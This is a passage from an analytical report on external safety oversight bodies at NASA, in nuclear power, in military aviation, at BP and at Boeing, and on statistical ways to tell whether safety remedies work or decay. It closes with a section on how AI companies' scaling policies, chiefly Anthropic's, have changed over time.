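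In April 2002, less than ten months before Columbia broke up, Richard Blomberg told a House subcommittee that he had "never been as worried" about shuttle safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *This Time, Space Shuttle Concerns Will Be Heard*. His term as the panel's chair had just ended. In *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, he called it the strongest safety concern the panel had voiced in his 15 years with it. His main complaint was that NASA was planning only a short way ahead.

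However, the panel had not identified the hazard that destroyed the orbiter. It wrote its next report before the accident and published it in March 2003. The panel described cracks, leaks and other signs of age and urged NASA to reconsider how it certified the shuttle's systems, but the Los Angeles Times (2003) noted that the 106-page report did not mention foam debris. The panel's part-time advisers learned about the shuttle from NASA's engineers, who had come to treat foam debris as routine, so the advisers had little reason to single it out.

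All nine members of NASA's safety panel resigned in September 2003, after members of Congress called the panel ineffective and the Columbia investigators said it lacked influence. In CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit*, the chair, Shirley McCarty, described "a very big sense of frustration". She said NASA had not been receptive when the panel urged it to install a crew escape system and to have the safety officer for each flight report to someone outside flight operations. If her account is accurate, the proposal about safety officers anticipated part of what the Columbia investigators later recommended.

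NASA named new members to its safety advisory panel that November. They could call on the agency's Engineering and Safety Center for technical support, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel*. This gave them access to more analysis, though still from NASA's own engineers. A 2005 law required the panel to report annually to Congress as well as to the NASA Administrator.

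Today's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has more visible influence. In 2021 it asked NASA to set a long-term strategy, create a board of senior leaders to manage risk across the agency, and integrate the management of its programs. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the panel judged that NASA had made substantial progress, partly by putting its separate moon programs under one office. But three years is a long time to wait if a hazard is urgent, and the panel's own judgment is the main evidence that its advice worked.

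The panel's members normally do no detailed technical analysis. They meet quarterly, visit NASA's centers, and talk to senior leaders and other staff. In the same report, they wrote that they had seen no evidence of open reprisal against people who raised safety concerns. Investigators later heard how badly that summer's Starliner meetings had gone. This does not amount to reprisal, but long interviews about a single decision probably reveal more than the panel's regular meetings do.

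According to NASA's summary of the panel's February 2026 annual report, the panel recommended re-examining the objectives of Artemis III, then planned as a lunar landing. NASA's new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed the flight to a docking test in Earth orbit. The panel welcomed the change, but it is unclear how much its advice influenced the decision.

Many of the risks moved to Artemis IV along with the landing. Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, reported in October that the panel would soon recommend, in much the same words as before, re-examining that mission too. NASA was requiring only one uncrewed landing beforehand, which had to include an engine restart but not a return to lunar orbit. Panel member Charlie Precourt said the panel had been told that fueling the lander would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is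 building one of the landers, replied that it would take six to eight. A board without its own analysts can point out such a disagreement but cannot easily settle it. Isaacman also wants to land astronauts before January 2029, so he has a strong reason to find the existing plan acceptable.

### Checking NASA's return to flight

After losing the shuttle Columbia, NASA convened a temporary board, the Return to Flight Task Group, under the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey. The group judged whether the agency had carried out the 15 recommendations that the Columbia investigators wanted in place before the next launch. It could not ground the shuttle, but launching despite its objections would have embarrassed NASA.

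Before the July 2005 launch, the members told NASA that they had no concern serious enough to stop it. Kestenbaum reported in *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*, a story for the American broadcaster NPR, that they found the agency had met 12 of the 15 recommendations. The other three called for NASA to stop the tank shedding debris, toughen the orbiter against impacts, and develop ways to inspect and repair damage in orbit. These were the recommendations closest to the physical cause of the accident, so "12 out of 15" made the shuttle sound more thoroughly fixed than it was.

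Seven of the 26 members, including a former astronaut, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office and a former undersecretary of the Navy, published a long dissent in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They accepted that the improvements were real but objected that counting recommendations one at a time missed how NASA was managing the work, which lay outside the group's formal task.

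The dissenters gave many examples. NASA set more than a dozen launch dates, most only a few months ahead. Engineers repeatedly said they would have chosen different solutions if they had known they had two years. NASA chose sensors to inspect the orbiter before establishing how small a patch of damage the sensors needed to detect. When a repair method looked unlikely to be ready, managers declared that the flight did not require it. The dissenters thought that once mandatory achievements become "goals", employees conclude that nothing is mandatory.

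For example, the tank's engineers had many gaps in their proof that the tank met its requirements. They proposed listing these in a "Verification Limitations Document", arguing that they would then need no waivers. NASA was under pressure to reduce its thousands of waivers, and the document would have kept the number down without closing any of the gaps.

The dissenters also found that the program had justified accepting ice on another part of the vehicle with the same reasoning it once used for foam. It cited "flight history" because ice had not badly damaged that area before.

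Covey disputed their account. He told Kestenbaum that many members had seen the same events differently, and that several who had run large, complex organizations did not sign. The dissenters said they had the advantage of hindsight, but they wrote their criticisms before the launch, during which the tank again shed large pieces of foam. Although they had not specifically predicted that failure, they had warned that the models NASA used to judge debris gave single estimates without showing how uncertain those estimates were, which made it hard to know how much risk remained.

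The group disbanded after submitting its report, so none of its members were responsible for following up on these complaints. One of the dissenters, Susan Helms, now chairs the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which is required by law to examine management and culture.

### Peer pressure at nuclear plants

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident had urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. INPO's members fund it and supply its governing board, but it has enough members that no single company can easily punish it for a harsh report.

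Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced people on loan from other plants. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, question staff and review records, then discuss the results with the company's chief executive. INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives when they meet.

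Other executives have reason to be annoyed by a colleague's bad grade, because an accident at one plant could turn regulators or the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this situation. A poor grade also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the grades into account in setting premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO.

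Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and its two top executives left. INPO probably had more influence because the NRC could close plants.

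Plants became much more reliable in INPO's first two decades. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 1990s it had about one. INPO deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners had their own financial reasons to keep reactors running.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. There had been signs for years, including rust that clogged an air monitor's filters so often that staff had begun changing them every other day instead of every month. The company had also repeatedly postponed a modification that would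 have made the lid easier to inspect and clean.

INPO had not uncovered the corrosion on its visits, and neither had the NRC. The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, then let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Davis-Besse had a good reputation at the time, which may have made its oddities seem less alarming. Peers from other plants know the equipment well, but they may also share the industry's assumptions. Many engineers believed, for example, that boric acid on a hot reactor lid would dry into harmless powder.

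INPO later told its members to discuss the case with their managers, examine their own safety culture and list any long-standing abnormal conditions they could not explain. The last instruction targets the kind of evidence that staff at Davis-Besse had grown used to. INPO was still in existence to give that instruction, and it could check on later visits whether plants had complied.

### A regulator for British military aircraft

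On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Investigators concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine how the aircraft had come to fly with this hazard.

Haddon-Cave's 2009 report concentrated on the Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument that an aircraft is safe enough to operate. BAE Systems had prepared it between 2001 and 2005, leaving many hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors, and that the people involved treated it as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. The Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to stop it from being approved.

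The ministry thus already had an outside reviewer, but the ministry had hired it for the project, and the reviewer did not insist on reading the evidence. Haddon-Cave also found that years of reorganization and cost-cutting had distracted senior people from airworthiness. He recommended an independent authority to control the rules.

The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority writes the safety rules for military aircraft, certifies designs, approves the organizations that build and maintain the aircraft, and audits compliance. It can restrict or withdraw an approval. A separate system of "duty holders" makes named senior officers personally responsible for risks to life, and they are expected to halt flights if a risk becomes unacceptable.

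The authority is more independent of the armed services than of the government. It works outside the chains of command that run air operations, but the ministry pays for it and the Defence Secretary grants its powers. In 2015 the ministry made it part of a larger Defence Safety Authority.

In 2012, two Tornado jets collided off Scotland, killing three of the four crew members. The inquiry listed the lack of a collision warning system among the contributing factors, and the Ministry of Defence had been considering such a system since the 1990s. The collision exposed a limit to the regulator's power. A regulator can identify a risk, and a duty holder can restrict flying, but neither can necessarily make the ministry buy new equipment.

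Military aircraft crashes are too rare, and the flying has changed too much since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, for a simple before-and-after comparison. No public evidence has emerged of another failure on the scale of the Nimrod safety case. That is encouraging, but the Nimrod failure also came to light only after an aircraft caught fire.

### BP's panel and independent expert

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate companies, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP appointed and paid an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state.

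The Baker Panel published its report in January 2007, after visiting BP's five US refineries, hiring technical consultants and surveying thousands of workers. Its central finding was that BP had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Slips and falls happen often enough to count every month, but their rate is a poor measure of the risk that a tower will overflow with flammable liquid.

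The panel anticipated that BP's attention might fade, so it recommended an independent monitor for at least five years. BP chose Duane Wilson, a panel member. He reported every year to BP's board of directors on progress at the refineries, and the company published his reports, but he could not impose penalties or close a unit.

In October 2009 the federal workplace safety agency proposed a record fine of about $87 million against BP, mainly because it believed the company had not corrected hazards at Texas City as it had agreed to after the explosion. BP contested this, but later paid $50.6 million to settle part of the case. Wilson, who was appointed as a result of the explosion, had been in the role for more than two years when the dispute arose.

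On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and led to the largest marine oil spill in American history. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were aboard that day, partly to praise the crew for seven years without a lost-time injury, the kind of figure the Baker Panel had warned BP about relying on.

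Neither Wilson nor the panel had a mandate to look at offshore drilling, so the disaster does not show that they did their work badly, but it does show how much a narrow mandate can leave out. SUBSAFE's scope is also narrow, but it covers the systems that could flood a submarine. BP's covered only the business where the last accident had happened, although the same directors oversaw drilling.

The presidential commission on the spill recommended that the oil industry create a safety body modeled on INPO. In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its main lobbying organization, the American Petroleum Institute. The commission had advised against housing such a body there because the institute campaigned against regulation.

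### Boeing's committee and the expert panel

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In August 2019 Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Its members are directors, so they outrank the factory managers, but they also have a duty to shareholders. They can question executives and ask the full board to replace them. The committee is less independent than the other bodies described here, and it depends heavily on what management tells it.

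Boeing also announced a safety management system, an organized way to find hazards, rank them and check that the fixes work. According to the aviation news service The Air Current, Boeing had already pledged such a system in a 2015 settlement with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over production problems. The FAA formally accepted one for Boeing's commercial airplane business in 2020.

A law passed that December required the FAA to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. The members came from airlines, manufacturers, unions, universities and government, including NASA. They read thousands of pages of documents and interviewed about 250 people, but they had no power to order changes.

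Before they reported, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused exit, blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight on January 5, 2024. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to allow repairs, and the aircraft left without the four bolts that should have held it in place. The required record of the removal did not exist.

The expert panel reported the next month that senior management and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The Air Current quoted the panel's conclusion that Boeing had not produced measures showing whether its safety initiatives worked. Boeing had asked staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little attention to seeking or listening. The NASA dissenters had made a similar complaint in 2005, that more people were talking but few were listening.

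At a U.S. Senate hearing, lawmakers described the report's 53 recommendations as a basis for future aviation law. But the panel had finished its work, so others had to follow up on them. The FAA had more direct influence. After the blowout, it capped 737 production at 38 planes a month, and it did not raise the cap to 42 until October 2025. Boeing thus had to satisfy the FAA about its production quality before it could earn more from the 737.

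In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, blamed the blowout on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. It also criticized the FAA for not catching repeated problems with records of removed parts. The FAA had the power to limit production, but it used that power only after the blowout, too late to prevent the lapse.

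Boeing reported in 2025 that it had sent the FAA a comprehensive set of actions in response to the expert panel. It had also doubled the number of employees promoting its safety system, to more than 1,000, and encouraged wider use of its reporting channel, according to AviationPros. These mostly measure effort. To answer the panel's criticism, Boeing would need to show results, such as fewer parts removed without a record. At the start of 2026 it still needed the FAA's agreement to increase production further, which gives it a reason to produce such evidence.

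### Features that accompany lasting effect

The bodies differ in several ways at once.

| Body | Who appoints and pays | Main power | Publishes? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | NASA, as required by law | Advises NASA and Congress | Yes | Permanent |
| Return to Flight Task Group | NASA | Judged compliance with 15 recommendations | Yes | About two years |
| INPO | Nuclear companies jointly | Grades that affect reputation and insurance | Not the grades | Permanent |
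| Military Aviation Authority | Ministry of Defence | Sets rules, grants and withdraws approvals | Yes, in part | Permanent |
| Baker Panel and independent expert | BP | Advised BP and monitored progress | Yes | Panel over a year, expert five years |
| Boeing's safety committee | Boeing's board | Questions executives and advises the board | Little | Permanent |
| Boeing expert panel | FAA, as required by law | Recommended changes | Yes | About a year |

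The case for a lasting effect is strongest for INPO and weaker for the Military Aviation Authority. Both return to the same organizations year after year, employ people who can examine the work themselves, and can impose serious consequences after a bad finding. They also cover whole fleets or industries, so a company or commander cannot escape scrutiny by moving the risk to another unit.

Permanence alone seems to achieve less. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had existed for 35 years when its members resigned in frustration, and Boeing's committee had existed for more than four when the door plug blew off. Publication also seems less important than expected, since INPO keeps its grades private while NASA's panel has published warnings that the agency ignored. INPO's confidentiality may work only because the people who see the grades are able and motivated to act on them.

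Each of these bodies depends financially on someone it might offend. INPO's arrangement is probably safer than the NASA panel's, because its money comes from many companies, most of which want the worst performer to improve. The arrangement could still fail if the whole industry wanted a standard relaxed.

Seven bodies are far too few to prove that any of these features causes lasting improvement. Their records also cover different hazards, and accidents do not reliably show whether a board is good. The causation may partly run the other way. Nuclear companies gave INPO real influence when they feared that another accident would end their business, and that fear might have made them safer even under a weaker board.

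## Telling whether a remedy works or has relapsed

Most of the organizations described so far have too few accidents for accident counts to show whether a remedy works. Safeguards can decay for years without an accident, and managers are likely to take those quiet years as proof that the safeguards work.

### What a run of safe flights can show

Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, and the outcome of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

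*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After a long run of *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the risk of failure per trial is close to 3 divided by *n*. If the true risk were above the limit, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle's 25th and Columbia's was its 113th (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006, *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*), which leaves 87 safe flights in between. The program ended in 2011 with its 135th flight, so 22 safe flights followed the loss of Columbia.

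| Safe flights in a row | Highest risk per flight compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 22 (after Columbia) | 12.7%, or 1 in 8 |
| 87 (between the two losses) | 3.4%, or 1 in 30 |
| 299 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The shuttle averaged between four and five flights a year. At that pace NASA would have needed more than 60 years without an accident to show that the risk per flight was below 1 percent.

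These figures are upper limits, and the real risk may have been much lower. In NASA's later model, the risk just before Challenger's loss was about 1 in 10 per flight. At that risk, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is about 1 in 10,000, so if the model is roughly right, the shuttle did become safer. The 22 flights after Columbia are much weaker evidence of improvement. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would still have had a 68 percent chance of finishing the program without another loss.

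The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but drift means the risk is rising. An estimate based on a long clean record averages the early flights with the recent ones, so it may understate the risk of the next flight.

### Submarine losses before and after 1963

The US Navy's submarine record looks much stronger. By the usual count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since SUBSAFE began in 1963, it has lost one, the Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 20 by now, and if losses happen independently, the chance of losing no more than one would be less than 1 in 10 million.

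Luck therefore does not explain the difference, but several things changed besides the safety program. The fleet shrank from more than 200 submarines at the end of the Second World War to about 70 today, which makes losses per year a crude measure but cannot account for most of the improvement. If submarines had spent only half as much time at sea after 1963, the Navy would still have expected about 10 losses, and the chance of having one or none would be about 1 in 2,000.

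Nuclear propulsion is harder to set aside. A diesel submarine has to come up regularly to recharge its batteries, which puts it in the path of ships, and the batteries give off hydrogen that can explode. A nuclear submarine can stay deep for months, which avoids much of this danger but keeps its hull and pipes under high pressure for longer. Sonar, steel, navigation and training also improved over the same decades.

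A narrower comparison removes some of these differences. Between 1946 and 1962 the Navy lost two submarines, Cochino in 1949 after battery explosions and Stickleback in 1958 after a collision. Adding Scorpion makes three losses in about 80 years, two of them in the first 17. If the danger had never changed, the chance that at least two of the three would fall in those 17 years is about 12 percent. That is weak evidence of improvement. (The count leaves out Thresher, because its loss is the reason the comparison divides at 1963.)

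Even this comparison makes SUBSAFE look better than it should, because the program deals only with flooding and recovery from it. It could not have saved Cochino and probably could not have saved Stickleback. If Scorpion is left out because the evidence pointed to causes outside the program, those two should be left out as well, which leaves no losses on either side of the comparison.

A severe test of the equipment can be more informative than a count of losses. In January 2005 the submarine San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the boat to the surface. SUBSAFE exists to keep the hull intact and the boat able to surface, so this collision is better evidence that it works than many uneventful years.

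### Remedies that follow bad luck

Organizations usually adopt a remedy just after something has gone badly wrong. If bad luck contributed, the next few years will probably go better whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Imagine 100 chemical plants, each of which has a serious accident once every 10 years on average, entirely by chance. In any five-year period, about nine of them will have two or more accidents, about 20 in total. The owners give those nine plants a safety board that has no effect. Over the next five years, the nine plants can expect four or five accidents between them, so the board will appear to have prevented more than three-quarters of their accidents.

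The same problem makes the shuttle's record through 2002 look like stronger evidence for NASA's reforms than it is. One shuttle was lost in the first 25 flights and none in the next 87. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25, the chance of those 87 safe flights would have been only about 3 percent. But the first period ends at flight 25 because Challenger was lost on that flight. Without it, the comparison is between 24 safe flights and 87 safe flights, which gives no sign of any change.

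The best protection is a comparison group. A company with many similar sites can introduce the remedy at a randomly chosen few first and compare them with the sites still waiting for it. NASA could not have tested an agency-wide reform this way, because no part of the agency would have been left out for comparison.

### Famous failures and quiet successes

Investigators produced thousands of pages about Challenger and Columbia, but hardly anyone writes about a waiver that did no harm. This makes it difficult to tell which features of a failed organization were warnings and which are also common in organizations that didn't fail.

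Investigators can't tell from accident reports alone whether a backlog of old waivers is a useful warning, because they also need to know how common backlogs are in organizations that haven't had a disaster. Suppose that 10 organizations in 1,000 have a disaster, and that investigators find a large backlog at nine of them. If 80 percent of the other organizations also have a backlog, the chance of disaster for an organization with one is 1.1 percent, barely above the average of 1 percent. If only 20 percent of the others have one, the chance is 4.3 percent, and the backlog is a useful warning.

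Studying only successful organizations has the opposite fault. The Columbia investigators chose SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation as models because of their good records, and did not look for organizations that had followed similar rules and failed anyway. It can also be hard to transfer what works in one organization to another. Sociologists have studied high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues objected in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (2005) that these studies covered fairly simple systems whose parts have little effect on one another and that do not push technology to its limits as NASA's do.

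### A simulation of NASA's technical authority

A simulation can test a remedy against accidents that have not happened. In 2005 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated the Independent Technical Authority that NASA was then setting up. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the model, which uses equations to represent how quantities such as budgets, staff and risk raise or lower one another over time.

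In the team's first, simple model, successful launches raise managers' expectations, which increases the pressure to launch. Meanwhile, budget cuts and complacency reduce safety work. Accidents usually follow only years later, so the cuts seem harmless and managers make more of them. When the team ran the simulation, risk increased unnoticed and safety effort rose and fell in cycles. The team concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when a program seems most successful.

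The full model had nine linked parts:

- the level of risk
- the aging and maintenance of the shuttles
- the launch rate
- how successful management believes the program to be
- the resources given to safety
- the knowledge and number of safety staff
- the quality of their work
- learning from incidents
- the technical authority itself

The team ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent up or down. The authority lasted in more than 75 percent of the runs. In those runs, its effectiveness rose quickly, slipped as people began to think of safety as a solved problem, and then steadied, and risk stayed low for decades. In the example the team published, a serious incident or accident still occurred after about 70 years, when the equipment had become very old.

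In the remaining runs, the authority rose and then collapsed. It had too little money, support or staff to have a lasting effect, and accidents became frequent. NASA then put more resources into safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use them. Its overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers so that flights could continue.

Waivers therefore piled up only once risk was already rising fast, so their total is a poor early warning. The number of problems under investigation responded sooner. At first the staff kept up by working faster. As the load grew, they cut corners, which weakened their fixes, and eventually they could not deal with every case in time. The team also thought that the quality of the people joining the authority would be one of the best early signs, because employees know which jobs carry prestige and good engineers avoid an office that is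 losing influence.

Some declines would happen without gradual warning. In an earlier run of the model, contracting out more of the work made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer oversee its contractors, and then risk rose steeply.

The 75 percent figure is a share of simulated runs, not the chance that a real authority would last. Varying the assumptions by 50 percent instead of 30 might have given a different share. The model also drew on interviews, accident reports and Leveson's long experience with NASA, so some of its results may reflect what the team already believed about the shuttle accidents. The real authority lasted only about a year because a new administrator reorganized it. The variables the team listed include resources, training and prestige, but not a change in the leadership's views.

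### How organizations learn and forget

In a 2010 paper, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied how long organizations remember what they learn, using more than 4,600 attempts to launch rockets into orbit from nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these attempts, 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that after one year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. They also found that organizations learned little from near misses.

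If knowledge fades at a steady 11 percent a year, half of it is gone in about six years and 14 percent is left after 17 years, the time between NASA's two shuttle losses. But the estimates behind this extrapolation may be wrong.

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, identified a serious flaw in the usual way of studying such data. Researchers relate the outcome of each attempt to the running totals of earlier successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder applied this method to 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, so no learning was possible. It still produced statistically significant evidence that past failures made later ones less likely.

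For example, the attempts after the third failure, up to and including the fourth, are a string of successes followed by one failure. Within this group, failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, but only because the group ends when a failure happens. The same is true of every group except perhaps the last. The method therefore estimates that accumulated successes raise the risk of failure. Since the overall risk is constant, it has to offset this by estimating that accumulated failures lower the risk. The running totals also wander instead of settling around a fixed value, so chance patterns pass the standard significance test far too often.

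Bennett and Snyder then analyzed records of more than 111,000 American liver transplants. The usual method suggested that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as the one the method produced from random numbers. They also used a simpler test, checking whether a death within a day of surgery changed the risk for the hospital's next patient. If anything, the next patient was more likely to die, with a risk of roughly 1.9 percent instead of 1.2 percent, though this estimate was imprecise.

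Bennett and Snyder named Madsen and Desai's paper as an example of the usual method, but cautioned that they had not refuted any particular study. Madsen and Desai let old experience count for less over time, which makes their totals behave differently from the simulated ones, so the flaw may affect their results less. Rockets also differ from transplants, because engineers can spend months tracing why a launch failed, while a patient may die of an illness that no surgeon could have overcome. The criticism has still gained support, and Bennett and Snyder's paper won a prize from its journal in 2026. Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the flaw had shaped a whole literature's conclusions.

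### Drug makers after a serious error

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler avoided part of this difficulty by measuring what companies focused on rather than whether they failed again. They developed a theory from the two shuttle accidents and tested it on 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of these companies had a serious error, such as a drug that was withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new warning on its label.

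After an error, drug companies ran more and larger clinical trials, published more about the results and applied for fewer patents. In *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016), an article on Fernando Fischmann's website, Polidoro wrote that the caution extended to a company's other drugs, and that all these effects faded over time. He wrote that just after an error, managers require proof that a product is safe before launching it, but later they will launch it unless someone proves it unsafe.

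UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) gave the direction of these changes but not their size, and a small dip in patents would hardly show that priorities had changed. Trials and papers are also an indirect measure of safety. Regulators may demand more trials after an error, so a company that runs more of them could be obeying orders rather than learning. Eight years is too short to follow many companies through a second error, so the evidence for repeated cycles is weaker than the evidence that caution fades.

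Gopesh Anand, John Gray and Enno Siemsen measured decay at drug makers more directly, using years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection records to see how well factories kept to their quality routines. They reported in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* that adherence tended to decay at many plants, and that an FDA inspection halted the decay. Mergers appeared to make it worse, while being acquired seemed to help. Anand suggested in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable* that a healthier buyer may bring better quality control.

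This is some of the best evidence on relapse, because the researchers did not choose the factories for having had a disaster. But it concerns routines such as following a procedure correctly, and a factory can follow every procedure while its managers accept a dangerous design.

### Early signs of relapse

An organization that cannot wait for accidents to show whether a remedy works has to track something that changes more often. A measure can change often and still be a poor guide, as BP found when it relied on counts of personal injuries. The signs below are plausibly connected to the remedies themselves, but nobody has tested them together on a group of organizations that includes those that stayed safe, so they are reasons to investigate rather than proof of relapse. They are listed roughly in order of how good the evidence is.

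- Inspectors keep finding the same fault. The FDA study supports this best, because it found decay across ordinary factories and showed that outside inspections interrupt it. An organization can track what share of findings have appeared before, and should check again soon after a merger.
- Safety staff become more junior or leave more often. In the MIT simulation, a decline in the quality of recruits was among the earliest signs of trouble. The drug researchers also listed staff turnover and new executives among the causes of forgetting. According to McKnight (2019), in *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*, Paul Sullivan, the admiral who testified about SUBSAFE, gave a similar explanation in a lecture: after a couple of generations of managers, the people in charge have never lived through a disaster. Useful figures include years of experience,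 the number of good applicants for each post, and how many people move from safety to project jobs.
- Problems wait longer for investigation. This also comes from the simulation, and Dulac and colleagues warned that a short queue may only mean that nobody is telling the investigators about problems. They suggested comparing it with an independent record, such as NASA's problem database.
- The safety budget shrinks relative to the work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recalled that the "silent safety" system before Challenger had lost staff, independence and authority through budget cuts. The evidence comes from accidents and from the simulation, so it does not show how often organizations cut such budgets safely. A year without harm after a cut is little reassurance, because the damage may take years to appear.
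- Objections go unanswered. The supporting evidence is a handful of cases, such as the O-ring memos that received no reply. The age of the oldest open objection is more informative than the number of objections. It is also worth recording whether managers ask objectors to prove that something is dangerous.
- Old waivers accumulate. The shuttle had thousands of them, but so might many organizations that never had a disaster, and in the simulation the total rose too late to be a useful warning. The age of the waivers may be more revealing, along with the share that managers renew without new evidence.

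Managers can also gradually come to accept worse figures, so it is best to record each figure when the remedy begins, decide then what change would require action, and give both the figures and the criteria for action to someone outside the project.

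## Applying the remedies at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models face commercial pressure much like the schedule pressure at NASA, and they have less experience of what can go wrong. One of their main safeguards has been a written policy that states in advance which risks they will not accept. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

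A safeguard of this kind may exist only on paper, or it may be operating but never have had to stop something the company wanted to do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's original promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The changelog in the July 2026 edition records most of the later changes to the policy.

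| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Doubled the time between full evaluations to six months and dropped a fixed safety buffer | Frequent deadlines made for rushed tests, and nobody could calculate the buffer reliably |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added danger thresholds, but dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not group neatly into levels |
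| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required security against sophisticated insiders at the level then planned | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Made the promise to pause depend on competitors | One company pausing alone might leave the world less safe |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Revised two thresholds, gave outside trustees more say over reviews, and let fewer staff see full risk reports | The thresholds were hard to define, and some information was too sensitive to share widely |

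In its log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses under the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, and the next version allowed six months instead of three. It did not design some tests to establish the safety buffer, and the next version dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its technical reasons were plausible. But both times it missed a requirement and then relaxed it, as happened with the O-rings. The timing of version 2.2 raises a similar question, because eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed the higher security level.

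Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went much further. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

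- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

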